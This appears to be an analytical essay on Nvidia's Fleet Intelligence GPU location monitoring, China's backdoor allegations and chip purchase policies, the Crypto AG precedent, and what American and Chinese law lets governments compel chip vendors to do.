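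Nvidia has fought such proposals hardest where they involve disabling chips. In August 2025 it argued that a kill switch would give hackers a way into the chip and create other weaknesses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company said. This is a strong argument against a kill switch, since anyone who stole the secret that operates it might be able to shut down data centres worldwide. The argument is weaker against openly disclosed location verification. A chip that signs a random number gives attackers one more thing to study, but breaking the signature would let them lie about the chip's location, not turn it off.

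Supporters of tracking can point to smuggling cases. A Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter to Nvidia cites several prosecutions over alleged schemes to divert its products to China, including GPUs worth millions of dollars that went through Malaysia and elsewhere. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a more recent case, in which Blackwell hardware turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. In response, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose which companies were buying its GPUs.

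Fleet Intelligence has made the industry's position harder to defend. Nvidia can still object to tracking circuits, but it can hardly claim that foreign data centres could never accept location checks when it requires them of its own neocloud customers.

### What an owner can refuse

A buyer's control over the monitoring depends on where it is located. The buyer can remove a monitoring program from a server but cannot remove a circuit from a chip. *Firmware*, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself, falls between the two, and the vendor can revise it after the sale.

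| Layer | What the owner can observe | What the owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Optional software | Source code, sample output and outgoing connections | Some measurements, or the whole program |
| Updatable firmware | Version numbers and fingerprints | An update, perhaps at the cost of failing an integrity check |
| Fixed circuits | The chip's behaviour from outside | The purchase |

Fleet Intelligence belongs mostly to the first layer. A customer can read the agent's code and save its output to a local file before connecting it to anything. The documented settings let an ordinary customer exclude particular components, reduce the health reports to one a day, switch off attestation, or unenrol a server, which deletes its credentials and stops the exports. A neocloud that used all of these settings would have nothing left to show an auditor, so Nvidia will presumably have to require that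 some of the monitoring stay on.

Nvidia's *Architecture* traces the data from the GPU through Nvidia's driver and two monitoring tools before it reaches the agent. A customer could not tell from the agent's code whether the driver or firmware did something else as well.

Firmware is a bigger problem because an update may make a harmless version harmful. The owner can postpone an update, but Nvidia's integrity check tests whether the configuration is up to date as well as genuine, so staying on an old version that the owner's experts have studied could look like non-compliance. The owner could at least see from the fingerprint that the firmware had changed, though not what the change did.

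A vendor can't change a fixed circuit with an update, so an owner who has examined one has some assurance that it will stay the same, but few owners could examine one. The secret key that Nvidia's chips use for attestation is also in the hardware, and if an owner somehow destroyed it, the chip could no longer prove its identity. Nvidia's statement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking or kill switches is the claim that matters most to a foreign buyer, and it is the hardest to check because so few buyers can examine the circuits.

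### A route out of the building

The rigged cipher machines sent nothing extra, but a chip that reports on itself has to send its telemetry out of the building. The owner can control this by allowing the server to contact only Nvidia's published addresses, passing that traffic through a *proxy* (an intermediary computer that the owner runs), and recording how much goes out and when. Encryption hides the contents in transit, but the owner can compare the amount sent with the amount the agent writes to a local file. If the file grows by 50 kilobytes a minute while the server sends 5 megabytes a minute, the server is probably sending other data too.

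Counting the outgoing traffic would not catch a very small leak. Many signature methods use a random number, and a rigged chip could keep trying new ones until the last eight bits of the signature matched eight bits of a secret. That would take about 256 attempts, and the signature would still be valid and look like any other. With one attestation a day, the chip could leak an entire 256-bit encryption key in 32 days. There is no evidence that Nvidia's chips do this.

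Cutting the connection entirely would stop even that leak. A government laboratory that does its own computing could do this and lose little. A neocloud sells computing over the internet, so it has to keep some connection open, although it can block the traffic to Nvidia. Its servers would then disappear from the inventory, as smuggled ones would, and since the November announcement it also risks Nvidia refusing to sell it more chips.

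Some of the things buyers fear would not require the chip to send data out. A chip could stop working on a set date, or when its licence expired, without a network connection. The encryption in an accelerator could also have a hidden weakness like the one in the H-460. Nvidia's confidential-computing feature uses encryption to protect customers' data while the GPU processes it. If that encryption were weak, anyone who could intercept the data might be able to read it, and the owner's traffic records would look normal.

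## How have China and other buyers responded to monitoring in American chips?

The Chinese government complained about tracking and kill switches in Nvidia's chips roughly four months before Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned the company over the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could be sold in China under American export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the CAC demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and provide supporting documents.

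### What the CAC alleged

TRT World (2025) quotes much of the regulator's statement. The CAC said serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, but it did not describe any. It noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions. It also said American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

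The CAC was right that members of Congress had proposed location verification for chips. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* mentions Senator Tom Cotton's bill, and Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) points to a similar proposal by Representative Bill Foster. But neither proposal had become law, and a bill that would require companies to add location verification is poor evidence that the H20 already had it.

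The experts called the technology "mature," which could mean that they had found a shutdown mechanism in an H20, or only that engineers knew how to build one. The CAC's statement contained no test results, code or measurements, and no public technical evidence seems to have supported the allegation since.

Some Chinese commentators also treated the matter as unproven. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, a member of an industry ministry expert committee, on how Nvidia would harm itself if its chips "really have backdoor risks". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

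### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia replied the same evening in an email to the Southern Metropolis Daily, a Chinese newspaper. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It later published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* attributes to David Reber, the company's chief security officer.

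Reber was writing for Washington as much as for Beijing, and he addressed the "pundits and policymakers" who wanted the law to require kill switches. He mentioned only briefly that some people suspected the chips already had them. He warned that a built-in kill switch would create a danger from hackers and damage trust in American technology. When researchers found the flaws called Spectre and Meltdown in ordinary processors, governments and companies hurried to remove them, and Reber thought it would be perverse to add flaws on purpose. He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in the 1990s.

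Reber compared a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He distinguished it from the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, which is optional software under the user's control. He wrote that Nvidia's own monitoring software worked "with the user's knowledge and consent". Foreign neoclouds know about Fleet Intelligence, but their consent means less now that Nvidia requires them to install it.

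The email denied remote access and Reber denied spyware, but neither addressed whether Nvidia could locate a chip. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed the existence of location software that customers would have to install. This does not show that the H20 contained a hidden tracker, but it does suggest that the CAC's unnamed experts were right about how advanced the tracking technology was.

### Beijing's limits on buying

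Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks discouraging purchases of the H20. The advice was strongest for government and national-security work, and it applied to both state enterprises and private companies.

China then took tougher measures. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November, according to Reuters, the government told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

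In December 2025 President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20. The US government would take a 25 percent cut. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection before going to China. This stop let the government collect its money, but it was unlikely to reassure buyers who worried about tampering.

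Officials from China's planning commission and industry ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many Nvidia H200s they wanted and what they would use them for. The officials were considering letting companies import Nvidia chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025) reports that Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, but Beijing had not yet approved any purchases.

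By July 2026, Chinese officials were telling large internet companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running a finished model. Several companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each over the following months.

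In November 2026, about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, at least three times as many as Beijing had reportedly been prepared to approve. These figures come from unnamed sources, and neither the Chinese ministries nor Nvidia answered questions about them, so they may be quite inaccurate. Still, it is fairly clear that Beijing was slowly letting in some American chips while keeping most out.

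### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese companies wanted the chips despite their government's reluctance. One person told CNA that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. This was about three times the price a year earlier, even though the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

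ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Beijing may not let the companies receive them, but companies that seriously expected a foreign government to switch off their Nvidia hardware would be unlikely to order so much of it.

Other buyers have obtained chips illegally. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped send about $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still defending his company's dealings with Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying Nvidia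 had "counted every one" of its GPUs there.

Huang's account changed the next month. On 3 December he told a Senate committee he was sure that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. JawaPos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respona Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* reports that he said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after its staff visited a site and found empty boxes instead of computers.

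Chinese firms also rent the chips abroad, which was a major source of supply by two estimates. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, with smuggling adding another 7 percent. The estimates cover different periods, and both predate any effect of the American rules of November 2026.

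A company that rents a GPU in Malaysia has less control over it than over an H20 in its own building. It cannot inspect the server, choose the monitoring software or disconnect the network. Its code and data also sit in another country, on equipment that the operator might have to report to an American vendor. Chinese companies accepted this because renting gave them chips they could not legally buy. Their behaviour suggests that they thought the computing power was worth the exposure, but not necessarily that they thought the chips were safe.

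In November 2026, journalists asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does a good deal of defence research, had bought several H200s despite the American controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). If the reports are true, at least one sensitive state institution, of the kind Beijing had warned most strongly about the H20, was willing to use an even more powerful Nvidia chip.

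### What Beijing said about tracking

Official Chinese statements in late 2026 largely avoided the CAC's language of backdoors. When a journalist asked on 3 November about Nvidia's reported limit on its partners' Chinese business, Mao said she did not know the details and that all parties should cooperate in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way (每经网, *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道*, 2026).

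China's tone hardened when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips on 16 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning an attempt to apply American law in other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures. It complained that Chinese firms could not get the chips, and the full text of its statement, in 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), does not mention backdoors, tracking or the security of the chips.

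No Chinese ministry or regulator appears to have commented on the Fleet Intelligence requirement by early December 2026, although reporters were asking about Nvidia that week. After Huang's testimony, Guo said only that China opposed turning economic and technological questions into political and security ones. That position seems inconsistent with the Chinese regulator's treatment of the H20 as a security question the year before.

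The Chinese press reported the requirement. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) warned readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system. It also noted that Nvidia had given no start date and had not detailed which customers must comply or whether the requirement covers equipment they already own.

Nvidia's announcement refers to neoclouds outside the United States. Read literally, that includes Chinese ones, though Nvidia may not intend the software requirement to apply in China. If a Chinese company with legally imported H200s had to install the software, it would be sending location data about Chinese computers to an American firm. The CAC would then have a documented case of the sort of tracking it complained about in 2025.

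### Security fears, domestic industry and bargaining

Observers have offered several reasons for Beijing's behaviour, and more than one may be right. The security explanation fits the August 2025 guidance well, because the strongest warnings covered government and national-security work. An official who only wanted to help Huawei sell more chips would have had less reason to single out that work.

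Beijing's approval of H200 purchases makes it less likely that Chinese engineers had found a specific problem in the H20. The two chips belong to the same generation of Nvidia designs. If the CAC had discovered a kill switch in the H20, it is hard to see why Beijing would have let the country's biggest internet companies install thousands of H200s a year later. The approvals do not rule out a general fear that American chips might be unsafe.

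The preference for Chinese chips in inference is harder to interpret. Disabling a company's GPUs during a training run would delay its work, while disabling the GPUs that answer users' questions would stop its service, so a government worried about kill switches might allow American chips for training and insist on Chinese ones for inference. A government that wanted to help its own manufacturers might do the same, because Chinese makers have yet to match the H200, which companies particularly want for training.

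There is more direct evidence for industrial policy as a motive. The proposal to make companies buy Chinese processors along with Nvidia's would give Huawei and other domestic makers customers, but it would not remove a backdoor from the Nvidia chips. It would also give companies a fallback if the American chips stopped working or Washington cut off the supply. CNA attributes the stockpile in Hong Kong to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, which is consistent with both motives.

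Bargaining may partly explain the timing of the summons. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that it came days after trade talks between the two countries in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 sales. By casting doubt on the H20, Beijing could show that it did not consider permission to buy a weakened chip much of a concession. A better offer came in December, but Tom's Hardware links it to American worries that export bans were speeding up China's own chip development, and there is no evidence that the summons brought it about.

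Beijing's bargaining was easier to see in November 2026, when it extended a pause on its own restrictions on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a week after threatening countermeasures over the rental rule. The minerals are used in chips and military equipment, so letting the pause expire would have been an easy way to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" but had many options. That restraint may also explain why officials said nothing about Fleet Intelligence, a smaller matter than the rental rule.

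The evidence most strongly suggests that China wants to depend less on a supplier that the American government can control. It would want this even if no Nvidia chip had a backdoor. Washington needed no kill switch to ban sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allow them again in July, and Chinese buyers had to plan for the next change.

### Buyers outside China

Cloud companies in South-East Asia had a strong incentive to accept monitoring even before the announcement of 30 November. Tom's Hardware reports that those wanting to become official Nvidia partners already had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so a company that refused would have put itself at a disadvantage. Their enrolment is therefore weak evidence that they trust the software.

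The American rule of 16 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that data centres already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get approval to continue. Qualifying shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt, which puts local neoclouds at a disadvantage even if they are willing to report their chips' locations.

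Southeast Asian governments have shown more public concern about smuggling than about monitoring. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year, and Malaysia's trade minister wanted Nvidia to disclose more about its customers. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. These countries have a lot to lose if they stop receiving chips under American licences, which gives their governments good reason to keep any doubts about tracking to themselves.

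Gulf buyers have accepted reporting conditions to get advanced American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department said both would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements. We can't infer from this what they would think of Fleet Intelligence in particular.

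The Italian publication TecnoAndroid raised practical questions of its own for cloud companies that use Nvidia hardware, including how the checks would work. Like Excélsior and The Business Times, it quoted no foreign neocloud or government for or against the requirement. Nvidia's rule was only days old and had no start date, so many buyers may have been waiting to learn whether it applied to them.

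### Who mentions Crypto AG?

Crypto AG came up in the earlier dispute over the Chinese company Huawei. When the Washington Post published its story on Crypto AG in February 2020, the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei's equipment out of their mobile networks because Beijing might use it to spy. The article compared the suspicions about Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to the Crypto AG case. China's Foreign Ministry used the revelations that month to criticise American spying.

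The comparison with Crypto AG seems to be much rarer in the argument over AI chips. The CAC did not mention it when explaining why it had summoned Nvidia, and neither did the Commerce Ministry in its statement on rented chips. Nvidia itself used the Clipper chip as its historical warning. This was convenient for an American company because the US government had proposed Clipper openly and public argument had helped to defeat it. Citing Crypto AG would have been awkward, since that company's executives, like Nvidia, denied that their products had backdoors.

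China had less reason than many other countries to cite the Crypto AG affair. It never bought the company's machines, so it could not present itself as a victim. It could also quote American lawmakers who were openly asking for tracking in exported chips, which was more useful evidence than a secret Cold War operation. Former customers such as Saudi Arabia and Indonesia would have a more direct reason to bring up the affair, since both bought Crypto AG's machines for years and now want Nvidia's chips.

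## What can a vendor's home government know, permit and compel?

Swiss criminal law nominally gave Crypto AG's foreign customers some protection. It forbids foreign intelligence services to spy on other states from Swiss soil, and the federal police were responsible for catching those that did. The police investigated the company twice but never established who owned it, and they were misled by the Swiss foreign intelligence service, which knew from 1993 who the owners were.

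### The police inquiries

The first investigation began in 1977, when Crypto AG's former head of research approached the police through army officers he knew from military service. This must have been Peter Frutiger, whom the company had just fired. According to the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary oversight committee, he said the firm belonged to German and American intelligence and deliberately weakened the devices it sold abroad.

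He was right on both points, but the police needed proof. The army's signals office wanted to examine a machine that the company had sold to another country, but didn't get access to one from a neighbouring state until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor finally refute the accusation, although the machine's circuits did not match the user manual. The head of the police had already decided in 1980 not to open criminal proceedings for the time being.

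The police had another chance in 1988, when Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to obtain Crypto AG machines through intermediaries. Someone inside the company gave the police customer lists and details of suspicious enquiries. The reports stopped when the officer in charge left, and his colleagues seem to have forgotten about the matter.

The second investigation followed Hans Bühler's accusations in 1994. The police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two of them could describe any tampering. Investigators could trace the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money. Justice ministry officials pressed Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board, to help them identify the owners. The CIA history and other files indicate that the managers had told Stucky the truth that spring,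 though in 2020 he denied having known.

The intelligence service could have settled the question immediately, but it told the police that it had no indication of foreign agencies behind the company. The GPDel concluded that the service had put its own spying and its relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement, which it had no authority to do.

### Who in the government knew

Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any one time. A briefing note in March 1994 kept the truth from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger. He was worried enough by the press reports to ask the army whether its own cipher machines were safe. The committee asked about Crypto AG that year and about cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but nobody told its members either.

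The service gained a good deal from its silence. It read foreign messages, and it could trade its knowledge of the weak ciphers with other intelligence services. The GPDel knows of specific cases in which the results were very useful to the Swiss authorities and army, but it does not describe them.

When the Swiss government merged its foreign and domestic intelligence services in 2010, the new director, Markus Seiler, learned that some Crypto AG devices were weak. In 2017 his staff tried to give him a note explaining how Switzerland had exploited them, but he refused it. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, ordered a review in 2019 and told the defence minister that August. The rest of the government heard in November, three months before the public did.

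The committee held that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did, because from the early 2000s their intelligence service was acting by agreement with the Americans. It also found the arrangement legal. Swiss law allows the intelligence service to use a company jointly with a foreign agency to gather information about other countries, and the foreign agency then no longer commits the crime of espionage. Swiss espionage law therefore protects a foreign customer only until the Swiss service decides to join the operation. The committee wanted the government to decide how much freedom the defence ministry should have in such operations and to weigh the political consequences beforehand, but it did not ask for a ban.

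The inquiry was unusually thorough, with testimony from 32 current and former officials and access to the service's operational files. But Swiss intelligence had destroyed other records as late as 2014, and the committee's more detailed report, about 90 pages long, is still secret.

### The successor companies

The government treated the companies that bought Crypto AG's business less carefully. One of them received a general export licence on 3 December 2019. Two weeks later the economics ministry learned that journalists were about to publish the story. The minister, Guy Parmelin, had the successors' general licences suspended, and his office told officials not to give the companies a reason. The GPDel found that he had no legal basis for the suspension.

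In February 2020 the ministry's export office also filed a criminal complaint over the old exports, although federal prosecutors had advised against it. Police secured almost 400 devices. The companies could still apply for licences for individual shipments, and had submitted 15 applications by May. In June the government postponed all decisions on them until the prosecutors had finished. Andreas Linde's Crypto International depended on exports, and by July he was preparing to dismiss nearly all his staff. The committee thought the delay probably breached the government's duty to act in good faith.

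The prosecutors closed the case in December 2020 without charging anyone. A special prosecutor later investigated who had leaked the committee's findings to newspapers. So the main punishment for decades of secret cooperation fell on a company whose new owner said he had known nothing about it.

### What Washington can require of a chipmaker

Boris Hagelin cooperated willingly and Crypto AG's later managers worked for the agencies, so nobody had to compel them. An American chipmaker is independent of the intelligence services, so its government's legal powers matter more.

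Export control is the broadest of these powers. BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions, such as regular reports on where the chips are. Exporters must keep records of controlled sales for five years and produce them if BIS asks. The agency can also influence a product's design without ordering any change, because a company that wants to sell abroad will build what BIS is willing to license, as Nvidia did with the H20. It is less clear whether existing law would let BIS require a tracking device in every exported chip, which may be one reason some members of Congress want a statute.

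BIS inspectors need a foreign government's consent to visit a data centre on its territory. But since 2022, BIS's policy has been to restrict exports to companies it cannot check because their governments keep refusing such visits.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. The agencies then choose the targets and require American communications companies to hand over the data, which can include stored messages and new ones as they arrive. Targets can include foreign companies and governments. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

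Congress last renewed the law for a full term in April 2024 and widened the definition of a company that must help. Two years earlier, the surveillance court had ruled that one company, a data centre according to the New York Times, fell outside the old definition. The new definition includes any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the type of company in the court case. Critics objected that the text covered much more than that type of company, and that the type was secret.

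An American company running GPUs in Malaysia could plausibly receive such an order, but a Malaysian company with no American business would be much harder to compel. This difference matters more because the November export rule exempts American-owned companies, so more of the region's new chips may end up with companies that American courts can reach.

Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026), but the surveillance continues. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets collection continue until that approval expires, on about 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must still hand over data (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

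Some were unsure this would hold up in court. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley predicting lawsuits and perhaps a temporary halt, while a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union expected no immediate effect. The lawyer has been right so far. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted Congress to act soon, before companies began refusing to comply. Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

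The CLOUD Act of 2018 mostly concerns criminal investigations. It requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Investigators need a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, depending on the data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened. Fleet Intelligence readings are on Nvidia's service, so storing them abroad would probably not keep them from an American court. Even if Nvidia did not count as a cloud provider under the Act, an ordinary subpoena could require it to produce its business records.

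*Secrecy orders* can stop a company from telling customers that it has handed data over. Courts can impose them in criminal cases. The FBI can also impose secrecy through national security letters, which demand certain customer records without a judge's prior approval and usually forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Since 2015, recipients have had a clearer right to challenge that ban.

The government's power to compel a company to change its product is much less certain. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought it, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. Orders under Section 702 can require any "assistance" necessary for the collection, which might include changes to a product. In 2017 intelligence officials told Senator Ron Wyden that they had never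 asked the surveillance court to make a company alter its encryption, but they did not say that the law forbade it.

### What Beijing can require

A buyer who chooses Huawei's chips over Nvidia's has to consider China's powers as well. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. It does not mention court approval or any particular kinds of data or equipment.

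Legal experts disagree about how much this adds. In 2018 Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm that Huawei had hired, argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make manufacturers install backdoors. It noted that the intelligence law requires agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little if a company can't realistically expect a court to protect it from the security services. Clarke's objection seems stronger, but it also makes the wording of Article 7 less important, because if Chinese companies couldn't refuse the security services anyway, they were in much the same position before 2017.

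China's rules on software flaws are more precise. Since September 2021, companies supplying hardware or software there have had to report a newly discovered security flaw to the industry ministry within two days. They may not share the details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker or, except in special cases, publish them before a fix is available. The government therefore often learns how to attack a product before its users can protect themselves. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the reports also reached bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

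The ministry takes the reporting duty seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintained it, as security researchers normally recommend. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry too.

These rules do not order anyone to create a flaw, but a government that knows about an accidental one for a few weeks may be able to use it like a backdoor. The vendor can then honestly deny having built a backdoor. American agencies also keep some of the flaws they discover secret, but American law puts no comparable general duty on vendors to report flaws before repairing them.

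China's security reviews mainly concern products entering the country. Operators of critical infrastructure must apply for a review if a purchase could affect national security, and the CAC can ask for documents and effectively exclude the supplier. In May 2023 the CAC announced that Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had failed a review, and it told these operators to stop buying the company's products. It did not publish the technical findings. Reviewers must also consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes might interrupt supply, so a product with no technical fault can still count as a risk because of the country it comes from.

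| Power | Data the vendor holds | Continuing collection | Changes to a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licences and audits | Yes | Yes, as a condition | Indirectly, by refusing to license other designs |
| Section 702 | Yes, for foreign targets | Yes | Disputed |
| CLOUD Act | Yes | No | No |
| US secrecy orders | No | No | No |
| China's intelligence law | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
| China's rules on flaws | Details of flaws | Each new flaw | Repairs only |
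| China's security reviews | What the CAC requests | Not directly | Indirectly, by excluding the product |

### Is legal power enough for distrust?

Governments have rejected foreign equipment because of such powers without publishing evidence that they had been used. In August 2018 Australia told its phone companies that it would be too risky to build 5G networks with suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". This was widely understood to mean Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE, though Australia did not claim to have found a backdoor.

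The argument is that a buyer cannot wait for proof, because a secret order may leave no trace. A vendor's denials don't help much either. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the vendor is secretly passing telemetry to its government. If the vendor would issue the same denial whether or not this was true, the denial should leave the estimate at 5 percent. In practice, a specific denial may be slightly stronger evidence, because American secrecy orders usually require silence rather than lies, and a listed company that lied to its investors could face lawsuits. Crypto AG had no outside shareholders who could sue when Michael Grupe falsely denied the accusations against it on television.

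But many governments, including friendly ones, can compel companies to help their intelligence services. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. A country without its own chip industry could hardly buy accelerators from anyone if it rejected products because of such legal powers alone.

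The Crypto AG case also shows that the absence of such a law gives buyers little protection. No Swiss statute forced the company to weaken its machines, and a buyer comparing the wording of Swiss and American law in 1975 would probably have chosen Crypto AG.

Legal power justifies distrust most clearly in the case of telemetry, because a court order could obtain the data without anyone touching the chip, and few people would need to know. A foreign government should therefore assume that the US government can get any location or usage data Nvidia holds, whether or not it has ever asked for it.

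The law is much less clear about a secret kill switch. Many engineers might notice one being added, and its first use would reveal it. Someone who fears a kill switch needs evidence about the chip as well as the law.

### Courts, disclosure and commercial loss

Defenders of American technology can reply that the United States restrains its agencies in ways that China does not. Courts supervise surveillance, the government publishes statistics about it, and technology companies have a strong commercial interest in resisting demands that would frighten foreign customers.

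Courts have sometimes restrained surveillance. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to FBI search tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The New York Times reported that the court ordered the FBI to rebuild the tools. No Swiss court scrutinized the cooperation over Crypto AG as closely.

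It is not much help to a foreign buyer, though, because the dispute was about Americans' privacy. The warrant requirement now before Congress would also protect only Americans, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out. A company can challenge an order on its own behalf, and the reported data centre won its challenge, but Congress then changed the definition. In 2008 Yahoo lost a challenge under an earlier version of the law, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

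Disclosure has been less reliable than the statute suggests. The government had until 13 September 2026 to publish the March ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. Two senators complained in late October that it had done neither, and the ruling was still unpublished in early December. Even so, the public knew within weeks that the ruling existed and roughly what the court had criticised. In Switzerland, the parliamentary oversight committee learned what the country's intelligence service knew only after 26 years.

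Companies care about legal limits. In April 2026 some American telephone companies warned that they might stop collecting data if Section 702 lapsed, because without the law they could be liable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). Crypto AG's managers never made such a threat, because the agencies doing the spying owned the company. Nvidia is independent, which is a real difference from Crypto AG and probably the best argument for giving its assurances some weight.

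The fear of losing business restrains the company more than it restrains the government. In April 2025, the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia had to warn investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, and the restriction went ahead anyway. The Swiss government likewise let a useful domestic cipher supplier lose its exports in 2020 while it decided how to handle a scandal.

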